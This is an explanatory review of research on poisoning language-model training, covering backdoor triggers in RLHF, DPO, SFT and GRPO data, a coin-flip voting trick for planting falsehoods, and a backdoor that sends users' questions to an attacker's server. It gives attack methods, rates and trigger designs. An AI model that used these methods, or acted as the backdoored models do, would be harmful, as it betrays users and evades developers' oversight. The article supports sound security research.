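The effect begins at a poisoning rate of 5%, but a dependable backdoor may need more. For a later contest to recover hidden triggers from poisoned models, Rando, Croce and colleagues used a rate of 25% to make sure the backdoors were strong (*Competition Report*, 2024).

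### Why PPO is the harder step

Corrupting the policy took ten times as much poisoned data as pushing the reward model's accuracy below chance. This is mainly because the attacker doesn't control the answers written during PPO, so the policy itself must write the harmful ones.

A rough calculation suggests this may happen rarely. Suppose the policy starts out giving a harmful answer to one triggered prompt in 20, and answers each prompt once (both invented assumptions). At a poisoning rate of 0.5% there are 212 triggered prompts, so the policy would write about 11 harmful answers for the reward model to score highly, while training on over 42,000 ordinary prompts would push it to refuse. Raising the rate to 5% would help the attacker in two ways. The policy would write about 106 harmful answers, and each would earn a larger advantage because the reward model's preferences would be more completely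 reversed.

This may also explain why the backdoor appears fairly suddenly. If the first harmful answers receive enough reward, the policy produces more of them, and those are rewarded in turn. Otherwise, refusal generalizes to the triggered prompts, and the policy soon produces no harmful answers to reinforce.

Rando and Tramèr suggest another explanation. Annotators often disagree, so RLHF has to tolerate wrong labels, and this tolerance might also protect it from malicious ones. Their own results cast doubt on this as the main cause, because the reward model, the part that learns from the labels, was corrupted when only 0.5% of them were poisoned. Honest mistakes are also scattered across all kinds of prompts, whereas the attacker's labels are all wrong in the same way whenever the secret word appears.

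The gap between learning a preference and acting on it also appears with DPO, not just PPO. In an experiment in *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) with 10% of the pairs poisoned, two models learned to prefer the attacker's answer on nearly all of the poisoned pairs, but the preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote to new prompts.

### Comparison with a narrower backdoor

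The best-known earlier attack needed far fewer examples. In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) poisoned a form of SFT in which a model learns many tasks from written instructions. In their main experiment, the trigger was the name "James Bond", and the goal was to make the model classify any text containing it as positive. They trained the model on ten datasets of film reviews, online comments and similar texts, and put poisoned examples into five of them.

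After training on data with 100 poisoned examples, a model with 3 billion parameters misclassified 92.8% of negative texts that mentioned James Bond. The test used 13 tasks absent from the training data, so the backdoor generalized to some extent. But the attacker only had to change a one-word judgment about texts containing a certain name. Rando and Tramèr wanted to make a model write whole answers on any subject, including those it had been trained to withhold.

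Wan and colleagues also chose their examples for maximum effect. They started from a simple classifier that adds up a weight for each word in a text. When such a classifier trains on a text labelled positive, the upward push on the trigger's weight is

$$x_T\,(1-p)$$

where $x_T$ is the number of times the trigger occurs and $p$ is the probability that the classifier gave to the label "positive". The factor $1-p$ is the same one that makes a flipped label push harder on a reward model. The best poison is therefore a text that repeats the trigger, looks very negative to the model and carries the label "positive". Wan and colleagues searched existing texts for such cases, using another language model to estimate $p$.

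The difference between the 100 examples and Rando and Tramèr's 5% is smaller than it seems. Each of the ten datasets contributed about 500 examples, so 100 is roughly 2% of the total. Rando and Tramèr's attack on the policy needed about 20 times as many poisoned records, but only two and a half times the share. The model was also trained on each example ten times, and after two passes through the data the misclassification rate was only 21.4%.

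The older attack is harder to stop in one respect, because it can work with correctly labelled examples. When Wan and colleagues used only such examples, including positive sentences about James Bond labelled as positive, 100 of them produced a misclassification rate of 55.6%, and 400 raised it to 77.6%. Having honest people relabel all the data would undo Rando and Tramèr's attack, which consists of wrong labels, but would not remove this poison.

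### Why the backdoor is universal

Rando and Tramèr call their backdoor universal because the trigger also worked on prompts and topics that were not in the poisoned data. They attribute this generalization to PPO. They also trained 7B models with SFT alone on the same data, at poisoning rates of 5% and 10%, rates at which the full attack succeeds. In these models, the trigger did not unlock harmful answers to unseen prompts. A plausible reason is that SFT trains the model to imitate particular answers, while in PPO the model generates its own answers to thousands of prompts and learns what the reward model scores highly in general.

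Later experiments support part of this account. *Backdoors in RLVR* (Guo, Shi and colleagues, 2026) compared backdoors planted by SFT with those planted by reinforcement learning that uses automatic checks instead of a reward model. With 200 poisoned examples, the SFT backdoor had an attack success rate of 78.8% on familiar kinds of harmful request but only 38.9% on unfamiliar ones, such as harmful tasks for AI agents. The reinforcement learning backdoor succeeded on 68.9% of familiar requests and 81.9% of unfamiliar ones. The comparison is indirect because the reinforcement learning attack used a long set of instructions as its trigger and involved no human ratings. The paper also tested RLHF, which was the hardest of the three methods to poison.

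But SFT can generalize further than Rando and Tramèr's check suggests. Sanderson and colleagues included 90 poisoned refusal examples in their SFT data, which were enough to produce an attack success rate of over 90% on unseen harmful questions before any further training.

The difference probably comes from the poisoned answers. Sanderson and colleagues replaced each refusal with a full, compliant answer. Rando and Tramèr only swapped labels, so their models imitated the worse of two existing answers, which is often not very harmful. In one pair that Sanderson and colleagues print from the same Anthropic data, a user asks how to attack a politician. The assistant says in one answer that it has no idea and in the other that the question is very serious. Neither answer complies, so swapping their labels teaches a model almost nothing about compliance.

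The variety of the poisoned prompts also affects how widely a backdoor works. Rando and Tramèr's murder-only attack used PPO and still produced a backdoor that worked mainly for murder. Wan and colleagues found something similar when they tried to make a model fail at any task that mentioned the trigger. They kept the number of poisoned examples at 756 and varied how many training tasks contained them. When the examples came from two tasks, the trigger lowered scores by 10.6 points, compared with 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. When they came from 36 tasks, it lowered scores by at least 42.9 points. PPO may help a backdoor generalize, but an attacker who wants it to work everywhere also needs varied examples.

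### The assumptions behind the attack

Rando and Tramèr based their model of the attack on Anthropic's training process as Bai and colleagues described it in 2022. Each assumption in the model makes the attack easier or harder than it would be in practice.

**The developer uses the same prompts for the reward model and for PPO.** Bai and colleagues at Anthropic did reuse their prompts, which would let the trigger reach the policy, but they also added 369,000 prompts written by a language model to the 137,000 from their helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. The 2,100 or so triggered conversations that made up 5% of Rando and Tramèr's data would be only about 0.4% of that mixture. Rando and Tramèr's test with two passes suggests that the share of triggered prompts matters more than their number, so the attack might well have failed in the process it was modelled on.

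Anthropic did little to check its labels. Bai and colleagues did not filter workers by the quality of their labels, and Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers' choices only about 63% of the time. Some honest errors looked like the attack. An early version of the task asked people to provoke harmful answers and then choose the *least* harmful one, and some got confused and chose wrongly. A developer also couldn't find the poisoned examples by searching for harmful prompts, since the dataset consists largely of them.

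But Anthropic spot-checked the workers' writing, and a reader would probably notice someone who ended every message with "SUDO". An attacker could avoid this with a more natural trigger. Sanderson and colleagues used the sentence "I need an honest answer, no games."

**The same person writes the prompt and rates the answers.** Rando and Tramèr point out that a developer could give the two jobs to different people. Suppose 5% of annotators are hostile, all of them know the trigger, and the developer assigns each prompt to a random rater. Hostile raters would then judge only one in 20 of the triggered prompts. Honest raters would judge the rest and teach the reward model that "SUDO" changes nothing. But developers have a reason to keep the jobs together. In Anthropic's task, the chosen answer became part of the conversation, so the worker could steer the model towards worse behaviour over several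 turns.

Rando and Tramèr thought it might be impractical for a few people to supply 5% of the data. But annotation work is often very unevenly distributed. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports that about 50 of some 300 workers produced around 80% of Anthropic's attempts to provoke harmful answers. That is an average of 1.6% each, so three or four of them working together could have reached 5%. Bai and colleagues report that roughly 20 workers produced 80% of the helpfulness and harmlessness data as a whole, an average of 4% each. However, the company also examined these workers' writing most closely. An ordinary user, as one of millions, supplies a much smaller share of the data.

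**The answers come from an old dataset.** Anthropic's models wrote them, not the LLaMA-2 models that Rando and Tramèr were attacking. The experiment could therefore underestimate or overestimate the attacker's chances. A real annotator could try prompts on the live model and keep those that drew a clearly harmful answer, which would make each label more informative than a random swap. But nearly all of Anthropic's harmlessness comparisons came from a model that had not yet been trained with RLHF. Ganguli and colleagues found that it was harder to get harmful answers from RLHF-trained models as the models grew larger. An annotator working with a later model may often see two refusals and have no harmful answer to choose.

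The SFT data is poisoned as well. A policy that has already imitated some harmful answers after "SUDO" is more likely to write them during PPO, which the attacker needs. Rando and Tramèr say in a footnote that they poisoned the SFT data for simplicity and that the attack also works when it is clean. But when Sanderson and colleagues later tested newer models with clean SFT data, poisoning 5% of the data for the reward model and PPO had almost no effect.

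## How the training method decides whether the poison survives

DPO trains the policy directly on the attacker's labels, while PPO trains it against a reward model learned from those labels, so the same poison should do more damage under DPO. Experiments mostly confirm this, but the gap depends on which labels the attacker flips, what the model learned in earlier training and how researchers measure the damage.

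### Choosing which labels to flip

Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Is Poisoning a Real Threat to LLM Alignment?*, repeated Rando and Tramèr's attack with DPO in place of PPO. They took the same 42,500 or so Anthropic comparisons, added a trigger to some of the prompts, swapped the labels and trained 7B versions of Llama 2, Mistral and Gemma. They report that poisoning 0.5% of the data, about 212 comparisons, was enough to produce harmful answers to triggered prompts, whereas PPO needs at least 4%. (Rando and Tramèr's own figure was about 5%.)

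The 0.5% figure holds only if the attacker picks the comparisons carefully. Pathmanathan and colleagues first trained a policy with DPO on the clean data. They then scored every comparison by how strongly that policy had learned the honest preference:

$$s = \beta\, d(x,y_w) - \beta\, d(x,y_l)$$

Here $d$ again measures how much more probable training has made an answer. The researchers poisoned the comparisons with the highest scores. The table shows GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, of how harmful the poisoned Llama 2 model's answers to triggered prompts were.

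| Poisoning rate | Random choice, 2 passes | Random choice, 5 passes | Chosen by score, 2 passes | Chosen by score, 5 passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.99 | 2.30 | 1.79 | 2.28 |
| 0.5% | 1.99 | 2.26 | 2.09 | 3.42 |
| 1% | 1.98 | 2.20 | 2.50 | 3.46 |
| 4% | 2.45 | 3.43 | 4.18 | 4.24 |
| 5% | 2.93 | 2.93 | 3.98 | 4.32 |

After five passes through the data, poisoning 0.5% of it with well-chosen pairs did as much harm as poisoning 4% at random. The DPO loss helps explain this because it weights each pair's gradient by one minus the probability that the policy gives to the pair's label. Under the clean policy, a flipped pair with score $s$ has a weight of $\sigma(s)$, which is 0.5 for a score of 0 and 0.95 for a score of 3. High-scoring pairs probably also contain two clearly different answers, such as a refusal and real compliance, which many of Anthropic's pairs don't.

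When the poisoned comparisons were chosen at random, DPO needed a poisoning rate of 4 to 5%, much like PPO. DPO stood out in these experiments for its weakness to carefully chosen poison. Rando and Tramèr's "oracle" attacker also chose comparisons by score but gained no consistent advantage. Pathmanathan and colleagues suspect that RLHF's two stages of learning protect it. That fits the earlier explanation of why PPO is hard to poison, because choosing the poisoned labels more carefully doesn't make the policy write more harmful answers for the reward model to score.

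The 0.5% and 4% figures are hard to compare directly, because the chosen 0.5% had barely any effect after only two passes, and most of Rando and Tramèr's PPO runs made a single pass. To compute the scores, the attacker also needs the full dataset and a copy of the model, which rules out hired annotators and ordinary users. A substitute model might not work. The top 0.5% of comparisons for Mistral and Gemma overlapped by 22%, but Llama 2's had almost nothing in common with either.

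Pathmanathan and colleagues also found that a lower $\beta$, which lets the policy drift further from the starting model, made the backdoor stronger. The trigger also mattered a great deal. When they flipped labels without adding a trigger, trying to make Mistral harmful in general, they had to poison 25% of the data even when they selected which examples to poison, and this had only as much effect as poisoning 50% at random.

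In a simplified mathematical setting, however, *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) finds that DPO becomes more resistant to poisoning, relative to RLHF, the further the attacker's target policy lies from the starting model. Resistance here means the number of comparisons an ideal attacker must add to steer the method towards that target. A model that complies with any harmful request is far from one that refuses, so by this measure DPO should be the safer choice. But the theorem covers only the data needed to move the ideal solution. It leaves out the difficulty of getting a real policy to write harmful answers during PPO, which seems to provide most of the protection.

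### Poisoning more than one stage

Developers often get SFT examples and preference data from different sources, and an attacker might reach either or both. Sanderson and colleagues tested each possibility on four models: Qwen3 with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama 3 with 8 billion. They poisoned the SFT data by pairing harmful requests that contained the trigger with compliant answers, and the preference data by flipping labels, as Rando and Tramèr had.

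A backdoor planted only during SFT could work on more than 90% of triggered requests immediately afterward, but DPO or PPO on clean preference data then brought that rate close to zero in all four models. Because the clean data contained no triggers, the models presumably learned to refuse so consistently that they also refused triggered requests.

Poisoned DPO data had a much larger effect. The most detailed results are for the smallest model, Qwen3 1.7B. The record counts below assume that Sanderson and colleagues used all of the roughly 42,500 comparisons in Anthropic's harmlessness data.

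| SFT poisoning rate | DPO poisoning rate | Poisoned records (approximate) | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | None | 180 | 0% |
| None | 1.5% | 640 | 92.8% |
| None | 2% | 850 | 100% |
| 0.5% | 1% | 450 | 100% |
| 2% | 0.5% | 300 | 60.8% |

Sanderson and colleagues compare attacks by adding up the percentages of data poisoned at each training stage. By that count, an attacker who poisons a total of 1.5% does better by splitting it between the stages than by putting it all in DPO. The split attack succeeded on 100% of the 250 test prompts and the DPO-only attack on 92.8%. The difference is only 18 prompts, but the split attack also reached a high success rate after fewer training steps.

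Adding the percentages is misleading because the datasets differ greatly in size. The SFT rate is a share of 4,500 refusal examples, so 0.5% is about 23 records, while 0.5% of the DPO data is more than 200. The split attack therefore used about 30% fewer records than the DPO-only attack, which makes it look better than the percentages suggest. Sanderson and colleagues also point out that 2% in SFT plus 0.5% in DPO works less well than the successful split despite its larger total percentage, but that attack uses fewer records.

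Sanderson and colleagues chose their DPO poison at random, so their 100% success rate at 2% poison also shows that random poisoning can succeed against DPO well below Pathmanathan and colleagues' 4 to 5%. They measured success differently, counting every answer that went along with a request, including vague offers of help, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues used an average harm score, which gives such answers little weight. They also updated all of the model's parameters, whereas Pathmanathan and colleagues trained a small set of added ones using LoRA, a method that takes less computing power.

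With PPO, the attack worked only when both the SFT examples and the preference data were poisoned. Poisoning the reward model alone had almost no effect, even with 5% of the comparisons poisoned. Adding poisoned SFT examples made the attack succeed on the three larger models, but it failed completely on Qwen3 1.7B, even with 10% of the preference data poisoned. (One chart of successful combined attacks names the 1.7B model, but this conflicts with the text and is probably a labelling error.) The clearest evidence comes from Llama 3 8B, whose answers to triggered requests became measurably more harmful only when both datasets contained poison. With 5% of the preference data poisoned, about 23 poisoned SFT examples were enough.

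This fits the previous section's account of PPO, in which the poisoned SFT examples train the policy to write the harmful answers that the poisoned reward model rewards. Poisoning DPO doesn't require those SFT examples because the harmful answers are already in its training data.

Some of the difference between DPO and PPO may come from the settings. Sanderson and colleagues set $\beta$, the penalty for drifting from the reference model, to 0.1 for DPO and 0.3 for PPO. In the formula for the ideal policy, the same gap in reward then shifts the log-odds between two answers three times as far under DPO. They also used LoRA only for PPO, although they raised the learning rate to compensate. A fair test would use the same drift penalty for both methods, and neither they nor Pathmanathan and colleagues ran one.

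### Whether the attacks have to be coordinated

Sanderson and colleagues also considered two attackers who don't know about each other and use different triggers. In Llama 3 8B, they poisoned 1% of the SFT refusal examples with one trigger and 1% of the DPO data with another. A clean reward model then scored the answers, giving lower scores to more harmful ones. The average was 1.14 without a trigger, 0.44 with the SFT trigger and −5.23 with the DPO trigger. With PPO and 3% of the preference data poisoned, the SFT trigger had no measurable effect and the other trigger had almost none. Two such attackers would thus gain little from each other, and the strong results require one attacker or several who share a trigger.

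Another experiment applied SFT, then DPO, then PPO with 5% of the preference data poisoned. Clean DPO data suppressed the SFT backdoor, and the poisoned reward model could not bring it back. But a backdoor introduced through DPO survived. The results were similar for Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B. They fit poorly with Sanderson and colleagues' view that clean preference training only deactivates an SFT backdoor, since poisoning did not reactivate it in the one experiment where clean training came between the two attacks.

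An earlier study of poisoned preference data, *Best-of-Venom* (2024), recommends using separate data for SFT and the reward model. This would prevent a single poisoned record from teaching the policy to write harmful answers and also teaching the reward model to score them highly. It would not stop an attacker who has access to both datasets, since Sanderson and colleagues' datasets were already separate.

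### A disagreement about clean SFT data

Rando and Tramèr state that clean SFT data does not stop their attack. Sanderson and colleagues' PPO result conflicts with this, even though both teams flipped labels in the same Anthropic comparisons. Rando and Tramèr give no poisoning rate or results for clean SFT data, and the PPO runs they report in detail all started from poisoned SFT models. Sanderson and colleagues measured the effect of clean SFT data directly, but in newer models and with a different training setup.

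The most likely explanation is that the models differed in how firmly they refused before PPO began. Rando and Tramèr fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on the preferred answers in Anthropic's data, many of which are only the less harmful of two poor answers. Clean PPO then made their models considerably more harmless, so the SFT models must have had plenty of room for improvement. Such a policy would write some harmful answers to triggered prompts even without SFT poison, and a poisoned reward model could reinforce them. In contrast, Sanderson and colleagues' SFT data paired nearly all of its 4,500 harmful requests with a plain refusal, and the resulting models almost never complied unless the prompt contained the trigger.

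Other differences could matter too, such as the poisoning rate, since Rando and Tramèr may have needed a rate of 10% when the SFT data was clean. They also looked for a shift in harmlessness scores, which can appear before a model complies outright. The choice of measure can't be the whole explanation, because Sanderson and colleagues also examined such scores and found no shift in Llama 3 8B when the SFT data was clean. Someone could settle the question by running the same PPO attack from two clean starting models, one with extensive refusal training and one without. If refusal training makes the difference, current assistants should be harder to poison through a reward model than 2023 models were, provided their SFT data is clean.

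### Preferring an answer without writing it

DPO does not always turn a poisoned preference into behaviour. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* is mainly about poisoned SFT data that also raises a model's benchmark scores, which gives developers a reason to use the data. The backdoor worked on 82 to 100% of test inputs in the SFT experiments, but a similar experiment with DPO, reported in an appendix, produced far weaker results.

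The trigger was any prompt about AI. The attacker wanted the model to express a negative view of AI even when nobody had asked for an opinion. In each poisoned pair, the preferred answer was negative about AI and the rejected one gave similar information without the negativity. The researchers took publicly available models that had already been through clean SFT and trained them with one pass of DPO on Anthropic preference data in which 10% of the pairs were poisoned.

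| | Pythia-2.8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoned training pairs in which the model gives the negative answer the higher probability, before DPO | 6.5% | 1.3% |
| The same, after DPO | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| New prompts about AI that get a negative answer, before DPO | 1% | 1% |
| The same, after DPO | 30% | 7% |

Part of the gap arises because the researchers measured the preference on pairs the model had trained on, and the behaviour on prompts it had never seen. The model may have learned to recognize particular pairs without learning the general rule.

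But a model could show this gap even on a single prompt, because DPO compares only two of the countless answers the model can write. In an invented example, a model gives a negative answer 0.1% of the time before training, a neutral answer like the rejected one 1% of the time, and other neutral answers 98.9% of the time. After training, the figures are 2%, 0.1% and 97.9%. The negative answer is now 20 times as probable as the rejected one, so the model passes the preference test, but it still writes the negative answer only once in 50 tries. DPO can even reduce its loss while making both answers less probable, as long as the probability of the rejected one falls faster. SFT's loss, by contrast, falls only when the example answer becomes more probable.

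This may also explain why DPO worked so well for Sanderson and colleagues. When training makes a model less likely to refuse a harmful request, most of the remaining plausible answers comply in some way, so the attacker gets what they want without promoting any particular text. By contrast, a neutral answer about AI has thousands of neutral alternatives, and making one less likely leaves the others.

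DPO does not always produce such low rates. In *PoisonBench*, Fu, Sharma and colleagues (2024) used DPO to train 22 models to mention a brand or a political subject when the prompt ended with "What do you think?". They poisoned 3% of the preference data and left the SFT data clean. Averaged over four targets, the trigger raised the share of answers mentioning the target by less than 1 percentage point in one model and by 82 points in another. Results also varied widely between targets within a single model. In Qwen2.5-7B, which is the same size and from the same family as the model with the 7% result, the increase was 78 points for Starbucks and 4 for Tesla. We can therefore learn little from a single success rate about how vulnerable DPO is in general, and the BenchDoor appendix reports only one run per model. KTO is probably no safer, since Hilel and colleagues found KTO and DPO about equally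 vulnerable to an attacker who could only write prompts and vote.

### Rewards from automatic checks

Training on automatically checked answers, as in mathematics and programming, uses no human ratings that an attacker could poison. This protection comes from the automatic check, although Sanderson and colleagues attribute it to GRPO. Combining GRPO with a reward model trained on votes would make poisoning possible again.

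An attacker can still poison the prompts. Guo and colleagues put about 200 poisoned problems into training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 problems in mathematics, science or programming, an average poisoning rate of 2%. Each poisoned prompt combined an ordinary problem with a harmful request, and its instructions led the model to stop as soon as it refused. The checking program, working as designed, checked only the solution to the ordinary problem. A refusal left that problem unsolved and earned nothing, while a response that complied and then solved the problem earned the full reward.

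GRPO magnifies rare successes of this kind. It reinforces each answer according to its advantage over the others in its group:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and the mean and standard deviation are those of the group. Guo and colleagues used groups of eight. If one answer complies and gets a reward of 1 while seven refusals get 0, the compliant answer has an advantage of about 2.6 and each refusal about −0.4. If all eight refuse, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the prompt. As with PPO, the model must therefore produce some harmful answers before training can reinforce them. To make this more likely, Guo and colleagues used a long set of instructions as the trigger, which made compliance somewhat more likely from the start, and kept the prompts on which other open models complied on some attempts but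 not others.

Llama 3 8B gave harmful answers to 75.7% of triggered requests after training on the poisoned mathematics data, compared with 10.7% after training on clean data. For poisoned Qwen2.5 models, the share was 74.4% at 3 billion parameters, 67.1% at 7 billion and 64.3% at 14 billion. Without the trigger, the poisoned models were about as safe as cleanly trained ones, and they scored about as well on ordinary tasks.

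The attacker must be able to edit the dataset, or at least publish a set of problems that a developer will download. Someone who can only rate answers cannot influence this kind of training. A user's prompt could become part of the training data only if the developer collected problems from conversations and had a reliable answer to check each one against.

### Harmless training that strengthens a backdoor

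Clean preference training suppressed Sanderson and colleagues' SFT backdoor, but later training can also strengthen a backdoor. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) used poisoned SFT examples to plant a backdoor in two models, Qwen3-8B and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. In the examples, an assistant sent the user's question to a server the attacker controlled and used the reply in its answer. The server could record the questions and, in this experiment, returned correct answers.

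After SFT, the models contacted the server on only 0 to 0.2% of prompts. The researchers then trained them with reinforcement learning on clean problems and an unaltered reward. Qwen3-8B did not contact the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it was doing so on nearly every training problem. Across the experiments with both models, the rate rose to 40–98% on training problems and 13–30% on unfamiliar questions.

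The habit spread because responses that used the server received higher rewards than the others in their group, which led GRPO to reinforce them. In one Qwen3-8B run, accuracy on the training problems rose from 44% to 97% as the model came to rely on the server. Training would not be expected to strengthen a habit that had no effect on the reward, and it would suppress one that lowered the reward. The habit also has to appear at least occasionally for training to amplify it. When Lai and colleagues planted a weaker version in Qwen3-8B, the same 600 steps of training failed to amplify it.

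Another version of the attack used a trigger, a standard instruction from multiple-choice exams. It needed only nine poisoned examples for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 30 for Qwen3-8B. Claude then contacted the server on about 73% of unfamiliar questions that included the trigger, and Qwen on about 30%. Without the trigger, the rates were about 7% and zero.

In one test, the server added a recommendation for a brand of 3D printer to its correct answers, and Qwen3-8B copied the recommendation into its responses. The copied text earned no reward itself, but training reinforced it along with the correct answers around it. On 103 new questions asking for a printer recommendation, mentions of the brand rose from 7% to 68%. Claude Haiku 4.5 still sent questions to the server but refused to copy the advertisement, so this part of the attack failed.

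The attack is demanding because it needs poisoned SFT data, a training environment with internet access and a server that stays online throughout training. It used no human ratings, so it isn't feedback poisoning in the sense used here. But the same mechanism should work in training on ratings. If honest users like a planted habit, their votes could strengthen it without further help from the attacker.

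The reward also explains why Sanderson and colleagues got a different result. Their backdoor made the model comply with harmful requests, which a clean reward model scores badly, so clean training worked against it, whereas Lai and colleagues' backdoor improved the score. The reward does not fully predict which backdoors survive, however. Lai and colleagues also cite a 2024 experiment by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which planted behaviours outlasted several kinds of safety training. A developer who tests for backdoors only before reinforcement learning could miss one that becomes common during it.

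## Poisoning with nothing but prompts and votes

An ordinary user of a chat assistant can rate only what the model writes, so a false claim can't get a thumbs up until the model has stated it. Hilel and colleagues list other reasons developers have regarded such feedback as safe: honest users should outvote a hostile one, and researchers have often described preference training as changing a model's tone, not its knowledge. Their paper, *LLM Hypnosis* (July 2025, revised 2026), describes how a user can get the model to write a falsehood of the user's choice and tests how far votes on it change the model's later answers.

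### Asking the model to flip a coin

In the main example, the attacker wants the model to state that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle. They ask it to flip a coin and reply that Wag is an animal from the jungle if it lands heads, or that Wag is a popular dog-walking app if it lands tails. The prompt forbids any explanation. The attacker gives the jungle sentence a thumbs up. If the app sentence comes up instead, they can give it a thumbs down or try again.

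The resulting record contains a user's prompt, an answer the model itself wrote, and a vote. The attacker has chosen the text of the answer without having access to the dataset.

Hilel and colleagues tested two versions of the prompt. "Flip" contains only the coin flip. "Flip + Q" adds the question the attacker hopes other people will ask, such as "What is Wag?", at the end. The model already connected the word "wag" with the app, even though the paper calls the wag fictional, so the attack had to displace an existing answer.

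Language models asked to flip a coin don't pick each outcome exactly half the time, but they come close enough for the attack. In a workshop poster, Hilel and colleagues report that Zephyr-7B, an open model, gave the attacker's sentence 68% of the time, Qwen 2.5 47% and GPT-5 43%. The GPT-5 figure shows only that a commercial model will write the sentence. Only OpenAI could test what happens when GPT-5 is retrained on the votes.

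### Why an even chance teaches most

A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not taken from the paper, shows why the coin flip is a good choice. Suppose the model can give only two answers to the prompt, the jungle sentence with probability $p$ and the app sentence with probability $1-p$. Let $\ell = \log\frac{p}{1-p}$ be the log-odds of the jungle sentence, which training can move up or down. Training on an upvoted answer raises the logarithm of its probability, and the slope of that logarithm is

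$$\frac{d \log p}{d\ell} = 1 - p$$

A vote for the jungle sentence therefore pushes harder when the sentence was unlikely. (The same factor makes a flipped label push harder on a reward model.) But the attacker can cast the vote only when the sentence comes up, which happens with probability $p$. The average push for each prompt sent is proportional to

$$p\,(1-p)$$

This is zero when $p$ is 0 or 1 and largest when $p$ is one half. The table applies the formula to an attacker who sends the prompt 1,000 times and upvotes every jungle sentence.

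| Chance of the jungle sentence | Upvotes | Push per upvote | Total push |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10 | 0.99 | 9.9 |
| 10% | 100 | 0.90 | 90 |
| 43% (GPT-5) | 430 | 0.57 | 245 |
| 50% | 500 | 0.50 | 250 |
| 68% (Zephyr-7B) | 680 | 0.32 | 218 |
| 99% | 990 | 0.01 | 9.9 |

The coin can be quite unfair without weakening the attack much. Even at Zephyr's 68%, the total push is 87% of the maximum. Downvotes help as much as upvotes. A thumbs down on the app sentence pushes the log-odds by $p$, and the attacker can cast one in a share $1-p$ of tries, so downvoting as well doubles the total push, which is still largest at the same $p$.

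The calculation covers only the first step of training, when KTO gives every vote the same weight. It also measures the push per prompt, not per training record. An upvote on a rare answer pushes the model nearly twice as far as an upvote on an answer with an even chance of appearing, but the attacker has to send about 100 prompts to get the rare answer, instead of two. An attacker who automates the prompts might not mind sending that many.

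Where users compare two answers side by side, as DPO requires, an even chance of a false answer is best for a different reason. To prefer the false answer, the attacker needs a pair with one false answer and one that isn't, and two independent answers to the same prompt differ in this way with probability $2p(1-p)$. Half of the comparisons are therefore usable at an even chance, but only about one in 50 at 1%.

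Hilel and colleagues derive the coin-flip prompt from three conditions for a good poisoning prompt. First, it should produce the target answer reasonably often, because otherwise the attacker has nothing to upvote (the factor $p$). Second, it should not produce that answer every time, because then the model has nothing left to learn (the factor $1-p$). Third, it should resemble the question that the attacker wants to affect, so that the change carries over. The formula doesn't cover this third condition, because it describes only how the model's answers to the coin-flip prompt change. Flip + Q adds the real question to try to meet it.

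### Choosing between two statements

To test the attack, the researchers trained Zephyr-7B with KTO on 2,000 records, 200 of them poisoned. They asked it questions such as "Which of the following statements about Wag is correct?", each with one false and one ordinary statement. The attack succeeded on a question if the model gave the false statement the higher probability.

Before training, this happened on 5% of the questions. After the Flip attack it happened on 51%, and after Flip + Q on 65%. When the researchers edited the dataset directly and paired the plain question with the false answer, it happened on 97%.

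A model that picked at random would score about 50% on this test, so the Flip attack took the model from almost always rejecting the false statements to choosing them about half the time. That is a troubling effect for a few hundred votes, but the model still didn't reliably prefer the falsehoods. Flip + Q had a larger effect, presumably because its prompts contained the question itself. The edited records, whose prompts consisted only of the question, had the largest effect.

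Two details of the test make the scores harder to interpret. In the printed examples, the false statement comes first in both the coin-flip prompts and the test questions. If the researchers kept that order throughout, part of the gain could come from a habit of picking the first option, which has nothing to do with wags. Shuffling the order would rule this out. In the published settings, the test and the training data also take their false statements from the same list, so some of the score may reflect familiarity with particular sentences.

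The researchers also tried four false financial headlines, including a 9% fall in the S&P 500 in one day and an emergency interest rate rise. In the revised paper, the model preferred the false headline on 80.7% of the questions after the attack (the poster gives 86.7%). That rate is higher than the wag's, but the attack raised it by less. The model already chose the false headline 34% of the time without any poison, so the gain was about 47 percentage points, compared with 60 for Flip + Q and the invented facts. Hilel and colleagues attribute the high baseline to the model being small and prone to making things up. In the 2025 version, the baseline also varied from 27% to 34% across models trained on ordinary feedback alone.

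In some cases, the true alternative did not contradict the false sentence. In one printed training record, the false sentence announces the interest rate rise, while the true one only describes the tools that the Federal Reserve uses. Both could be true, so a preference for the first does not show that the model has lost a correct belief about interest rates.

No one in the experiment voted for accurate answers about these subjects, because the ordinary feedback was about other things. That is realistic for an invented animal, but many people ask assistants about Apple or the stock market, and some would vote for accurate answers. The headline results therefore probably overstate how easily a user could plant false news about a well-known company.

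### Answering an open question

Users rarely give an assistant two ready-made statements. When the researchers asked open questions and had another model grade the answers, the invented facts mostly did not appear. The highest rate in the revised paper was 16%, and it required 5,000 poisoned records in a training set of 10,000. If both outcomes of a coin-flip prompt were equally likely, an attacker would have to send about 5,000 such prompts to produce that many records, or 10,000 if only the upvotes were used.

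The table compares the two kinds of test. The training sets behind the figures differ, so it gives only a rough picture.

| Planted with prompts and votes | False or insecure option preferred | Appeared in open-ended answers |
|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | 65% | 16% at most |
| False headlines | 80.7% | 8% (poster) |
| Insecure code | 53% (2025 version) | 60% |
| DPO instead of KTO | 11% | 5% |

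The poster gives 11% for invented facts in open-ended answers, "at large training data volume". Whichever figure is right, the attack changed which statement the model preferred much more effectively than it changed what the model wrote. The DPO experiment on negative views of AI, described in the previous section, had the same weakness.

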